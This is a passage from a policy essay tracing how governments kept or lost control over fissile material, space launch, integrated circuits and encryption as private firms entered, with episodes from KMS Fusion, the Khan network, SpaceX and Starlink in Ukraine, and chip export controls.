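KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, had its own investors but still ended up dependent on the government. It worked on laser fusion, in which a powerful laser heats and compresses a tiny fuel pellet until atoms in it fuse and release energy. The company hoped to generate electricity, but some of the physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs. The government's Livermore laboratory had a classified laser fusion programme by 1963, according to Mehlhorn's *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (2024).

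Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, became excited about the idea at a 1968 Soviet fusion conference, which he attended at the AEC's request. Scienceline (2015) reports that the AEC was not interested, so he did theoretical work with Defense Department money and then approached Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur. Siegel paid for a laboratory. Brueckner recalled in an oral history for the American Institute of Physics that Burmah Oil also put money in.

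*The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978), an audit for Congress, found that private money had paid for all of the company's work until 1974. On 1 May that year, KMS beat the national laboratories to producing the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, a sign that fusion was taking place. It then began asking for federal money, and had received about $22 million by February 1978.

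KMS had a smaller role under the new funding. The Department of Energy gave the national laboratories the job of proving that laser fusion could work, and KMS supported them, mainly by making fuel pellets and running smaller experiments. The company made the pellets well, but its laser performed badly. Later calculations showed that the laser could reach only about a quarter of the power KMS had promised, and dirty optical parts reduced its output further. Livermore had been developing better software for predicting a laser's performance, but Staats says it was not available when KMS made its proposal.

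The Federation of American Scientists reports that Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Department of Energy, recalled the government treating some of KMS's own technology as classified. His recollection alone does not show that secrecy ruined the firm. Siegel died in 1975, and the physics turned out to be much harder than Brueckner had predicted. KMS eventually fell apart, after what Inverse describes as some success but much less than he had promised. The government's advantage was that it could keep paying for decades without a product to sell. It was also KMS's rival, its main customer and the authority that decided what the company could publish.

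### When enrichment became cheaper

Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, did more than any other invention to reduce the cost of fissile material. Groves abandoned them during the war because they kept breaking down. In the late 1950s the AEC learned of a much better design from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the Soviet programme as a prisoner of war. A small American team then reproduced the technology in 15 months, according to one account in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

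This alarmed the AEC, partly because companies it did not control were making much of the progress. In a 1960 letter published by the National Security Archive, an AEC official said that private parties with commercial aims had done almost all the German work. The Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* describes how Washington had already ruled against a Brazilian attempt to buy German centrifuges in 1954. Brazil later acquired some machines. In 1960 the United States and its allies agreed to keep the technology secret.

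That year the company Union Carbide estimated for the AEC that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons material with centrifuges, and that a country with little industry would need about eight years with outside help. In 1964 it raised its estimate for an industrial country to eight years if that country knew nothing of American progress. Even an estimate of eight years implied that many governments could build a bomb if they were patient.

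Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their centrifuge work in 1970 and founded a joint company, Urenco. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, stole its blueprints. Pakistan bought dual-use parts from several foreign suppliers and built a secret enrichment plant. The National Security Archive describes American efforts to stop it as half-hearted, because Washington had other Cold War priorities.

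Khan later sold centrifuge technology abroad through middlemen and workshops in several countries. His network was the closest known thing to a private nuclear arms business, but its known customers were all states: Iran, North Korea and Libya. Khan ran a government laboratory, and it is still unclear how much Pakistan's leaders knew. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme soon afterwards, without having enriched uranium on any useful scale. Customers could buy machines and drawings from Khan, but they still needed a site, trained staff and years without interference.

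In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private actors from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. By then almost every country had a ban similar to the American one of 1946, at least on paper.

### What poorer states paid

Later nuclear states built their first weapons for far less than the United States did. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Its officials later put the cost at well under a billion rand, or a few hundred million dollars, depending on the exchange rate. David Albright called his 1994 article on the programme *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb*. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that the smallest programme might cost a few hundred million dollars, but a secret one could cost many times more.

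These figures are less reliable than the American ones because governments hide the spending and often leave out earlier investments. South Africa, for example, already had uranium mines, a research reactor and trained scientists. Spending more did not guarantee a weapon, since Iraq spent billions of dollars before the 1991 Gulf War and never finished one. Still, the difference between about $20 billion and several hundred million is too large to be explained by accounting. By the 1980s, dozens of large companies could have afforded what South Africa spent.

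### Private enrichment in 2026

Companies now enrich uranium in the United States, but seldom without government money or ownership. The government's own centrifuge project ended in 1986, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. In 1998 the government sold its enrichment business to private shareholders. The resulting company planned a large centrifuge plant in Ohio, ran into technical and financial trouble, went through bankruptcy in 2014 and emerged as Centrus Energy.

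A Centrus subsidiary later received a federal award of about $150 million to demonstrate the production of fuel for advanced reactors, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the industry. The government owns the fuel produced, so the arrangement somewhat resembles DuPont's. In January 2026 the Department of Energy announced a further $2.7 billion over ten years, split equally among that subsidiary, the French company Orano and the start-up General Matter.

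Urenco runs the main commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in New Mexico. The British and Dutch governments own two thirds of Urenco, and two German utilities own the rest. A more private venture, Global Laser Enrichment, applied in 2025 for a licence to build a plant in Kentucky. An Australian company developed the venture's enrichment process without government funding, but the US government classified part of it in 2001.

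An American enrichment licence limits how much uranium a company may hold and the level to which the company may enrich it. The company must account for the material, guard it, protect the classified parts of its equipment, and get government approval to export the technology. Enrichment companies have much of the equipment and knowledge needed for a weapons programme, but regulators would probably notice if one of them tried to start such a programme, and the company would have nobody to sell to. Private companies have therefore returned to enrichment, the most expensive stage of bomb-making, without becoming independent nuclear powers.

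### Could a group build a bomb if it had the material?

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever state might get the bomb next, to test whether secrecy about design was a serious barrier. The laboratory asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. By 1967 the physicists had produced a design on paper that the laboratory considered credible.

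The experiment made design look like a weak barrier, but its conditions were easier than in real life. The physicists had salaries and a library, and they didn't have to hide from the police. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and experts told them what the result would have been. Livermore also assumed that fissile material was available and did not require the physicists to build anything. The experiment tested whether a small country could manage the design, so it is weaker evidence about what a terrorist group could do.

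Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had the money but no nuclear material. Estimates of its wealth in the mid-1990s ran to around $1 billion. It recruited scientists, looked for uranium on a remote sheep station it bought in Australia, and asked in Russia about buying a warhead. Sara Daly, John Parachini and William Rosenau found in a 2005 RAND Corporation study that the cult failed to get anything useful in Russia despite its money and contacts there. It turned to nerve gas, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

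On paper, Aum may have had more money than South Africa spent on six bombs, but much of that wealth was property, and the cult was disorganised and impatient, so the sums are not directly comparable. South Africa also controlled its own territory, an advantage Aum could not buy. Its government could run a plant for years and decide whether to admit inspectors. Aum was subject to the Japanese police, who raided its buildings within days of the subway attack.

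Al-Qaeda also tried to buy nuclear material, which it could not produce. A former member, Jamal al-Fadl, testified in an American court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. The sellers were probably swindlers. Since then, police in several countries have seized small quantities of weapons-usable material, far less than a bomb would need, but nobody knows how much they have missed.

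Experts disagree about what would happen if such a group obtained enough fissile material. Carson Mark, Theodore Taylor and three other weapons specialists argued in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987) that a group could make a crude device, but that it would need several people with different skills and could not do it quickly. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier made a similar case in 2006, pointing out that a terrorist group does not need a weapon as reliable or safe as an army demands.

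John Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* (2010) lists about 20 tasks a group would have to complete, from finding a seller to delivering the weapon undetected. If each task had an independent one-in-two chance of success, the chance of completing all of them would be about one in a million. With a one-in-three chance, it would be about one in 3.5 billion. But these results depend heavily on the assumed odds, and a 90% chance at each step would give about 12% overall. The tasks are also not independent. A group that can complete one is more likely to complete the next, and it can sometimes try again after a failure.

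Bunn built his own model in 2006 and, using numbers he described as illustrative, got a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over a decade. No such attack has happened in the two decades since, which is some evidence against the higher estimates. But it can't rule out a 29% risk, because an event with that probability usually doesn't happen. Mueller seems right that people often underestimate the practical difficulties. But neither camp believes a terrorist group could produce its own fissile material, and Bunn's main recommendation is to secure the material that already exists.

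### Cost, material and law

Cost is a good explanation for why only governments built nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Nobody else would have spent $2 billion on a weapon that might not work and that only a government could use. Cost explains much less after the 1970s, when middling states and large companies could afford a bomb. If cost had been the only barrier, there should be many more than nine nuclear states, and perhaps a few private owners.

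From then on, getting fissile material was a bigger obstacle than paying for it. It takes years to produce, the plants need specialised parts, and governments guard the existing stocks. These barriers stopped Aum and al-Qaeda, which did not care about the law, but only delayed Pakistan and North Korea. Great-power control was therefore much more effective against groups without territory than against determined governments. If advanced chips are the AI equivalent of fissile material, controls on them should show the same difference.

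Law helps explain why companies with the money and skill did not become nuclear powers. General Electric, which helped run the government's plants, would have ruined its business by building a bomb for itself. But the law may have mattered less than it seems, because a company had no good use for a nuclear weapon even if it could legally own one. DuPont was free to stay in the nuclear business after the war and wanted to leave. We therefore cannot infer from this history how well a ban would hold against companies that expected to earn a fortune from the banned technology.

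## How did space launch pass from governments to private firms?

Companies built most American rockets from the start, much as DuPont built the Hanford reactors, but for decades the government paid for the rockets and decided what they carried. It then let companies run their own launches, helped some pay for new rockets, and bought much of what they sold. Companies had turned down a similar invitation to enrich uranium, which suggests that the terms mattered as well as the permission.

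### Rockets that began as missiles

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a version of the R-7, a missile designed to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. The United States also turned its Atlas, Thor and Titan missiles into space launchers. The two governments had therefore paid for engines, test stands and launch sites before anyone tried to sell launches. A private competitor would have had to pay those fixed costs again.

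A private launch firm would also have struggled to find customers. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and space agencies wanted most of the early launches, and they had their own rockets. The telephone company AT&T owned Telstar 1, a communications satellite, but paid NASA, the American space agency, to launch it in 1962.

NASA later became a competitor too. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, a NASA history (Hackler and Wright 2014), describes how the agency conceived the Space Shuttle as a cheap, reliable way to launch both government and commercial satellites. The Shuttle turned out to be expensive, but NASA charged commercial customers far less than its flights cost. Private enrichment companies had feared that the Atomic Energy Commission would undercut them in the same way.

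### OTRAG and Conestoga

Lutz Kayser, a West German engineer, founded the rocket company OTRAG in the mid-1970s with money from private investors, who could write off losses against tax. OTRAG wanted to build rockets by bundling many copies of one simple tube, 27 centimetres wide and 16 metres long, instead of using a few large, complicated stages as most rockets do. It would add more tubes for heavier satellites. The company hoped that mass production would cut the cost of reaching orbit by about 90%.

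OTRAG needed an empty area to test its rockets, and President Mobutu of Zaire leased it a huge tract in the south-east of the country. The company launched three rockets there in 1977 and 1978. A rocket that can orbit a satellite can also deliver a warhead, and the Soviet Union accused OTRAG of secretly developing missiles for West Germany. The background of the company's chairman, Kurt Debus, added to the suspicion, because he had worked on the V-2, the German missile of the Second World War, before he ran NASA's Kennedy Space Center. France and some of Zaire's neighbours also objected, and Zaire closed the site in 1979.

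The company then moved to Libya, whose government wanted missiles, so the suspicion grew. OTRAG made 18 test flights, the last of them from Sweden in 1983, and never tried to reach orbit. Political pressure hurt the company, but we can't tell whether OTRAG would have succeeded without that pressure. It had flown only small clusters of tubes, and a satellite launcher would have needed dozens to work together.

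Space Services Inc., a Houston company, had an easier time because its own government did not oppose it. Its first rocket exploded on a Texas island during an engine test in 1981. The company avoided much of the fixed cost of its next rocket, Conestoga I, by buying a surplus Minuteman nuclear missile motor that taxpayers had already paid to develop. In September 1982 Conestoga I became the first privately funded rocket to reach space, although it carried only a dummy payload and soon fell back into the sea.

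No single agency was in charge of private launches, so Space Services had to deal with several to get permission, including the State Department, which treated the flight as an arms export. A later and much larger Conestoga made the programme's only attempt at orbit in 1995 and failed 46 seconds into flight. By then another start-up, Orbital Sciences, had reached orbit with Pegasus, a small rocket dropped from an aircraft. NASA supplied the aircraft for the first flight in 1990, and the Pentagon's research agency was the first customer.

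### A licence to launch

Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act in 1984, which made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing private launches. An American company needs a licence even if it launches from abroad, so an American equivalent of OTRAG could not have escaped supervision by going to Zaire. Officials check the danger to people on the ground and consult the Defense and State Departments about national security and foreign policy. They can refuse a licence, suspend it, or block the launch of a particular satellite. Hackler and Wright note that the licensing office also had to encourage the industry it regulated.

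The US government had to oversee private launches because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and a 1972 convention makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground. States had faced a similar problem with privateers and eventually banned them. The United States instead accepted responsibility for private launches and required companies to carry insurance. Since 1988, companies have had to insure themselves up to a limit set by the regulator, and the government has undertaken to ask Congress to cover claims above that limit, up to a ceiling.

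The law created little business while the Shuttle still carried commercial satellites. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew, and that August President Reagan barred commercial payloads from the fleet. According to Hackler and Wright, aerospace companies then resumed production of expendable rockets for private customers. In 1998 Congress required the government to buy the launches it needed from American commercial providers.

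Private launch existed before SpaceX, but its American suppliers were mainly large defence contractors selling rockets derived from missiles. These rockets were expensive, and many commercial satellite owners preferred European or Russian ones.

### How NASA helped pay for SpaceX

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and invested about $100 million of his proceeds from the sale of the payments company PayPal. That money went into Falcon 1, a small rocket that failed three times before it reached orbit in September 2008. The American military paid for some of the early flights. A fortune of that size could get a company through several failures with a small rocket, but probably not with a large one.

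NASA planned to retire the Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In 2005 it set aside a fixed $500 million for Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a programme to help companies develop cargo vehicles. NASA usually bought spacecraft on cost-plus contracts, under which it covered the contractor's expenses and added a fee, so it paid for any overruns. Under COTS it paid an agreed sum each time a company completed a milestone, such as a design review, an engine test or a round of private fundraising. The company had to raise the rest of the money and cover any overruns itself, and it owned what it built.

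NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler in August 2006. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private money, so NASA dropped it in October 2007 and picked Orbital Sciences to replace it. The rule worked as NASA intended, because the agency stopped paying a struggling company long before spending the full amount. SpaceX had received $396 million by the end of the programme.

To become a lasting business, SpaceX needed a paying customer as well as development money. In December 2008, NASA also promised it $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights, 18 months before its larger rocket, Falcon 9, first flew. By comparison, *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* puts the company's total spending through two Falcon 9 flights at $800 million, including three launch sites, a factory, five Falcon 1 flights and the Dragon cargo capsule. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told NASA's historians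 that the company would probably be "limping instead of running" without the agency.

NASA offered launch companies much better terms than the Atomic Energy Commission had offered enrichment companies in the 1970s. It shared the cost, promised to buy the service and was about to withdraw its own vehicle. SpaceX could also start with a small rocket and sell rides to satellite companies, whereas a small enrichment plant of the old type made little sense. These differences seem enough to explain why investors backed launch and avoided enrichment, though Musk's willingness to risk his own money must have helped.

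### How much cheaper was Falcon 9?

SpaceX spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9 and $90 million developing Falcon 1, and NASA checked the figures. NASA's estimates of between $1.7 billion and $4 billion covered only Falcon 9, and NASA later revised them, so it is misleading to compare them with the combined $390 million, as people often do.

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) describes how analysts estimated what Falcon 9 would have cost under NASA's usual methods and under a more commercial approach. They entered the rocket's technical details into a cost model built on past government projects, then corrected the inputs after visiting SpaceX and ran the model again.

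| Estimate | Assumed contract | Test rockets included | Total (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, NASA's usual approach | Cost-plus | One | $3,977 million |
| First, more commercial approach | Cost-plus | One | $1,695 million |
| Revised | Cost-plus | Two | $1,383 million |
| Revised | Fixed-price | Two | $443 million |

(The parts of the $1,695 million estimate add up to about $1,659 million on a later slide, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

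The visit changed the estimates a good deal. NASA learned that Falcon 9 reused more of Falcon 1 and used more off-the-shelf hardware than it had thought, and found that its analysts had put some weights in the wrong category. The lowest estimate also rests on generous assumptions: no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and reliable funding.

The two revised totals differ by $939 million. About half of that is contractor fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs, which the fixed-price version leaves out. A company can forgo its fee but will still face unexpected costs, so some of the apparent saving is only a difference in what NASA counted.

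Without the two test rockets, the fixed-price estimate is $299.9 million, almost exactly what SpaceX reported. But the analysts had by then adjusted the model with SpaceX's help, so the match is not independent confirmation. NASA also says it never analysed in detail why its first estimates were so far from the actual cost. SpaceX attributed the gap to its small workforce, its intensive use of facilities and its practice of making most parts itself. It estimated that every dollar sent to an outside supplier cost it three to five dollars, because of overheads and profit.

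SpaceX very probably developed Falcon 9 for much less than NASA would have spent, though the study doesn't establish whether NASA would have spent three times as much or thirteen. It suggests that rockets were expensive partly because of how governments bought them, so outsiders who used past government budgets to estimate the cost of entry would have overestimated it.

### Reuse, Starlink and the stock market

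A conventional rocket is destroyed on its only flight, so the cost of each launch includes building a new rocket. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster, the large lower part of the rocket, after an orbital launch in December 2015, and first reused one in 2017. Reuse spreads the cost of a booster over many flights, although the company must still recover and repair the booster and build a new upper stage for each launch. The Miami Herald reports that used boosters flew 157 of the company's 165 launches in 2025, and that SpaceX had reused one booster 34 times.

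Reusing boosters saves money only if there are many flights. If customers want five launches a year, a company that flies each booster ten times needs a new one only every two years, and its factory is mostly idle. SpaceX solved this by becoming its own biggest customer. Most Falcon 9 flights now carry satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, which opened to customers in 2020. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Starlink had about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026.

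The prospectus also says that SpaceX has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. Much of that mass was its own satellites, which no competitor had a chance to launch. SpaceX made about half of the world's launch attempts in 2025.

SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, of which only $4.1 billion came from its launch segment. That segment made an operating loss of $657 million after spending $3 billion on Starship, the larger rocket meant to succeed Falcon 9. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that about a fifth of total revenue came from the US government. NASA's early orders were vital to SpaceX, but private subscribers to its internet service now help pay for its rockets.

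SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026. The sale raised a record $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO* (Avcioglu, 2026). The proceeds were roughly three times NASA's annual budget, so rockets no longer seem too expensive for private actors. Investors bought shares even though the company, which had absorbed Musk's AI firm xAI in February, lost $4.9 billion in 2025. Musk kept control, with about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, according to the prospectus.

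### Who depends on whom?

The American armed forces were slower than NASA to buy from SpaceX. In 2014 the company sued the Air Force for promising a large block of launches to United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without competition. The two sides settled, and the Air Force certified Falcon 9 for national security missions in 2015. By 2025 SpaceX was the main supplier. In April of that year the Space Force planned to give it 28 of 54 demanding missions over the next few years, with 19 going to United Launch Alliance and seven to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company.

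When President Trump and Musk quarrelled in public in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and judged most of them too important to cancel.

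Neither man carried out his threat. If they had, the government would have lost its means of getting crews to the station, and SpaceX would have lost a large customer and perhaps the goodwill of its regulators. The risks SpaceX disclosed to investors include harm to its government business from Musk's activities elsewhere, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).

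### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on them for communications and drones. Mint's *Russia-Ukraine war* summarises a Reuters report, disputed by SpaceX, on a Starlink shutdown in Kherson that September. Three people told Reuters that staff disabled at least a hundred terminals on Musk's order. According to the report, drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the shutdown may have delayed the offensive but did not defeat it.

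Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that, in a separate incident that month, Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Musk answered that Starlink had never worked there and that he had refused an urgent request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted the correction. Refusing to extend a service is less drastic than cutting it off during an attack, but in both cases the owner of a company decided whether a military operation would have communications.

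The Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service in 2023, which gave it more influence over the terms. In March 2025, Musk wrote that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but publicly promised never to do so (Observador, *Elon Musk terá mandado cortar serviço de internet por satélite*, 2025).

In February 2026 SpaceX used the same power against Russia. Ukrainian officials said Russian troops had acquired thousands of terminals and fitted some to attack drones. Ukraine and SpaceX drew up a list of approved terminals and blocked the rest. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, claimed that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many places. Reuters, whose story Večernji list carried as *Rusi paralizirani na bojištu, Ukrajinci*, could not establish how many terminals had stopped working, and Ukraine had an obvious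 interest in making the effect sound large.

In October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield, a more secure version of Starlink for governments, no longer worked properly on anything moving at 161 kilometres an hour or faster. The limit affected both attack drones and the interceptors that shoot down Russian drones. Gândul's *Elon Musk acuză Ucraina că a încălcat termenii și condițiile de utilizare* cites a source who told Fox News that Ukraine had no warning, although its agreements for the service, made through the US government, run until May 2027. Ukrainian soldiers learned of the limit by contacting SpaceX's customer support.

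News reports disagree about who ordered the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. Reuters reported on 16 October that the order came from the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Four days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given it. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to Musk, but adds that he first spoke several times with administration officials to find out what the president thought. All three reports rely on unnamed sources.

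The public statements do not settle it either. Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield. Trump said he did not know who had ordered the slowdown. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, denied that the Pentagon had issued any directive and pointed to SpaceX's terms of service. His relaxed view of a supplier's conditions was surprising, because his department had fought Anthropic over that company's terms earlier that year.

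Officials said the limits ended on 24 October. The same day, Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had restricted the civilian Starlink service, saying Ukraine had broken its terms by using it for offensive drone strikes. In Associated Press' *Ukraine Disputes Elon Musk's Claim That Its Military Violated Starlink's Terms* (2026), Beskrestnov replies that long-range strikes could not physically have used the service, since civilian terminals in Ukraine already stopped working above 70–90 kilometres an hour and did not work in Russia at all.

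The two main versions may be closer than they look. Musk could have made the decision because he believed Trump wanted it, or someone in the White House could have encouraged him without telling the Pentagon. If the order came from the White House, SpaceX was carrying out government policy, but if it came from Musk, he overrode an arrangement his government had made with an ally, and the government took more than a week to get his decision reversed. Other customers had even less say. Poland pays for Ukraine's Starlink access, according to The New Republic's *Ukraine Loses Starlink Access as Musk Says Zelenskiy Went “Too Far”*, and its foreign minister could only complain to Musk on social media.

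### What governments kept

The US government can still stop SpaceX from flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now issues launch licences, did not allow a second flight of the full Starship until seven months after the first one exploded in April 2023. The Federal Communications Commission decides which radio frequencies satellites may use over the United States and how many satellites a company may operate. In 2022 it approved 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites SpaceX had requested, and approved more later.

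Other countries control access to their own markets. In 2024 a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts during a dispute with X, Musk's social network. Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers in Brazil, but complied within days.

American export rules treat rockets as weapons, so SpaceX needs permission to share its technology with foreigners. Similar rules have kept most satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets since the late 1990s. Government contracts also give Washington influence over SpaceX, though less than when the company depended on NASA's business to survive.

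China opened its launch industry to private capital in 2014. The start-up i-Space reached orbit in 2019, and in 2023 LandSpace became the first company to reach orbit with a methane-fuelled rocket. LandSpace's larger Zhuque-3 reached orbit in December 2025, but its booster crashed during the landing attempt. State-owned companies still carried out most Chinese launches that year, and private ones often depend on state investors and government launch sites. Private Chinese firms have learned to develop and operate rockets, but none has bargaining power close to SpaceX's.

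In the United States, companies now develop the leading rockets and operate them for the government and for themselves. They have gained much less power to decide how armed forces use space, and most of that power comes from satellite services rather than launch. If a company refuses to launch a military satellite, the Space Force loses weeks or months but can often find another rocket. SpaceX could interrupt a Ukrainian drone mission immediately by cutting off satellite service, and Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to.

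## What happened to state control when civilian demand outgrew military demand?

Washington lost some of its influence over SpaceX as the company found other customers. Governments also lost influence over integrated circuits in the 1960s, and later over encryption software and small drones, as civilian sales grew. They have since regained considerable power over advanced chips but almost none over encryption.

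### Chips and their first customer

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor, a tiny electronic switch, in 1947 while looking for better parts for AT&T's network. Bell Labs' managers feared that the military would classify the invention and keep it off the civilian market. According to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011), they gave senior officers a private demonstration in 1948, partly to find out whether the military would do this, and the officers did not ask for secrecy.

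The armed forces paid to spread the technology. When Bell Labs held a symposium on transistors in 1951, the military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings. The Pentagon later made each chip supplier share its design with a second company that could produce an identical part, so that one firm's problems would not delay a missile. An antitrust settlement in 1956 also led AT&T to license its patents cheaply to anyone. These policies gave the armed forces a large and competitive industry to buy from, but made it very hard for any agency to keep the technology to itself.

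Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958, with little military funding but with military buyers in mind. According to FedTech (2018), the device moved into large-scale production because NASA chose it for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962 and the Air Force then chose it for the Minuteman II missile. Mowery reports the sales that followed, which can be used to estimate roughly what the government spent.

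| Year | US sales of integrated circuits | Government share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million |

Government purchases grew about fiftyfold while the government's share of the market fell by nine tenths. Sources disagree about that share in the mid-1960s. FedTech cites a documentary's claim that NASA alone was buying 60% of American output, which is hard to reconcile with 55% for the whole government in 1965. The economist John Tilton put the government's share that year at 72%, but his figures also fall below 40% by 1968, so the trend is in little doubt.

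Military orders helped create the civilian market that overtook them. Tilton found that each doubling of a chip's cumulative output cut its production cost by 20–30%. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the output, would bring the cost down to between 3% and 11% of its original level. The government bought chips while they were expensive, and computer makers followed once the price had dropped. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce, then an executive at the chip company Fairchild, estimated that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development spending, much of it by companies.

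### When the Pentagon could no longer set the direction

Chip companies increasingly designed for civilian customers. Intel's 4004, the first commercially available single-chip microprocessor, began as a product for a Japanese calculator manufacturer, according to War on the Rocks. By the 1970s, chips built to military specifications could survive more heat and vibration than commercial ones but often performed worse, partly because military procurement was slow.

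The Pentagon tried to close this gap in 1980 with a programme for very fast military chips. It planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten, and Mowery concludes that the programme missed its objectives. Intel refused to take part, and companies that joined complained that secrecy rules kept them from using the results in the much larger civilian market. By then the military accounted for less than a tenth of chip sales, so firms had little reason to accept its conditions.

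Defence officials then started subsidising the civilian industry. In 1987 American chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, and the federal government initially paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Its supporters argued that the armed forces needed an American chip industry, and that military orders could no longer sustain one. Economists still disagree about how much SEMATECH helped.

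The growth of the civilian chip market weakened the Pentagon's influence as a customer, but the US government regained power over chips by controlling who could get them. Civilian growth also helped concentrate production in a few companies, which made access easier to control. A leading memory-chip factory cost about $200 million in the late 1980s, and the most advanced factories now cost more than $10 billion. Only companies with enormous civilian sales can pay that, and most of their competitors have dropped out. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

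In 2020 the US government barred factories anywhere in the world from using American equipment or software to make chips for Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, without a licence. TSMC, Huawei's main chip supplier, stopped serving it. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, although it had also sold one of its phone brands. The US government could do this without being a large customer because it had legal authority over suppliers that TSMC could not replace. Current American limits on AI chip sales to China rest on similar authority.

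Governments can use export controls to stop a company from getting chips, but not to tell chip designers what to make. The controls may also only delay a determined state. In 2023, for example, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in a Chinese factory. Ben Thompson warns in Stratechery that China loses less by destroying TSMC's factories if it cannot buy their chips, and that it might have good reason to destroy them if AI became as powerful as nuclear weapons.

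### Encryption had no factory to watch

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Diffie (2007), in *Cryptography*, describes it as largely the domain of governments for most of the era of electronic communication. It was too expensive for widespread business use, and governments did most of the development in secret. Computers removed the expense. Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that by about 2000, computers could encrypt nearly a billion bits a second.

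Even with cheap computers, two people who wanted to communicate secretly first had to agree on a key. This was manageable for an army with couriers, but not for a shop with thousands of customers it had never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap.

Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 17. Bob secretly picks 3, does the same and sends back 10. Alice then raises 10 to the power of 7, Bob raises 17 to the power of 3, and both divide by 23. Each gets a remainder of 14, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10 would have to work out one of the secret numbers to find the key. This is easy here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary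 computers when the numbers are well chosen and hundreds of digits long.

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found similar methods a few years earlier. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but its lead gave Britain no control over the technology, because others could make the same discovery with pencil and paper.

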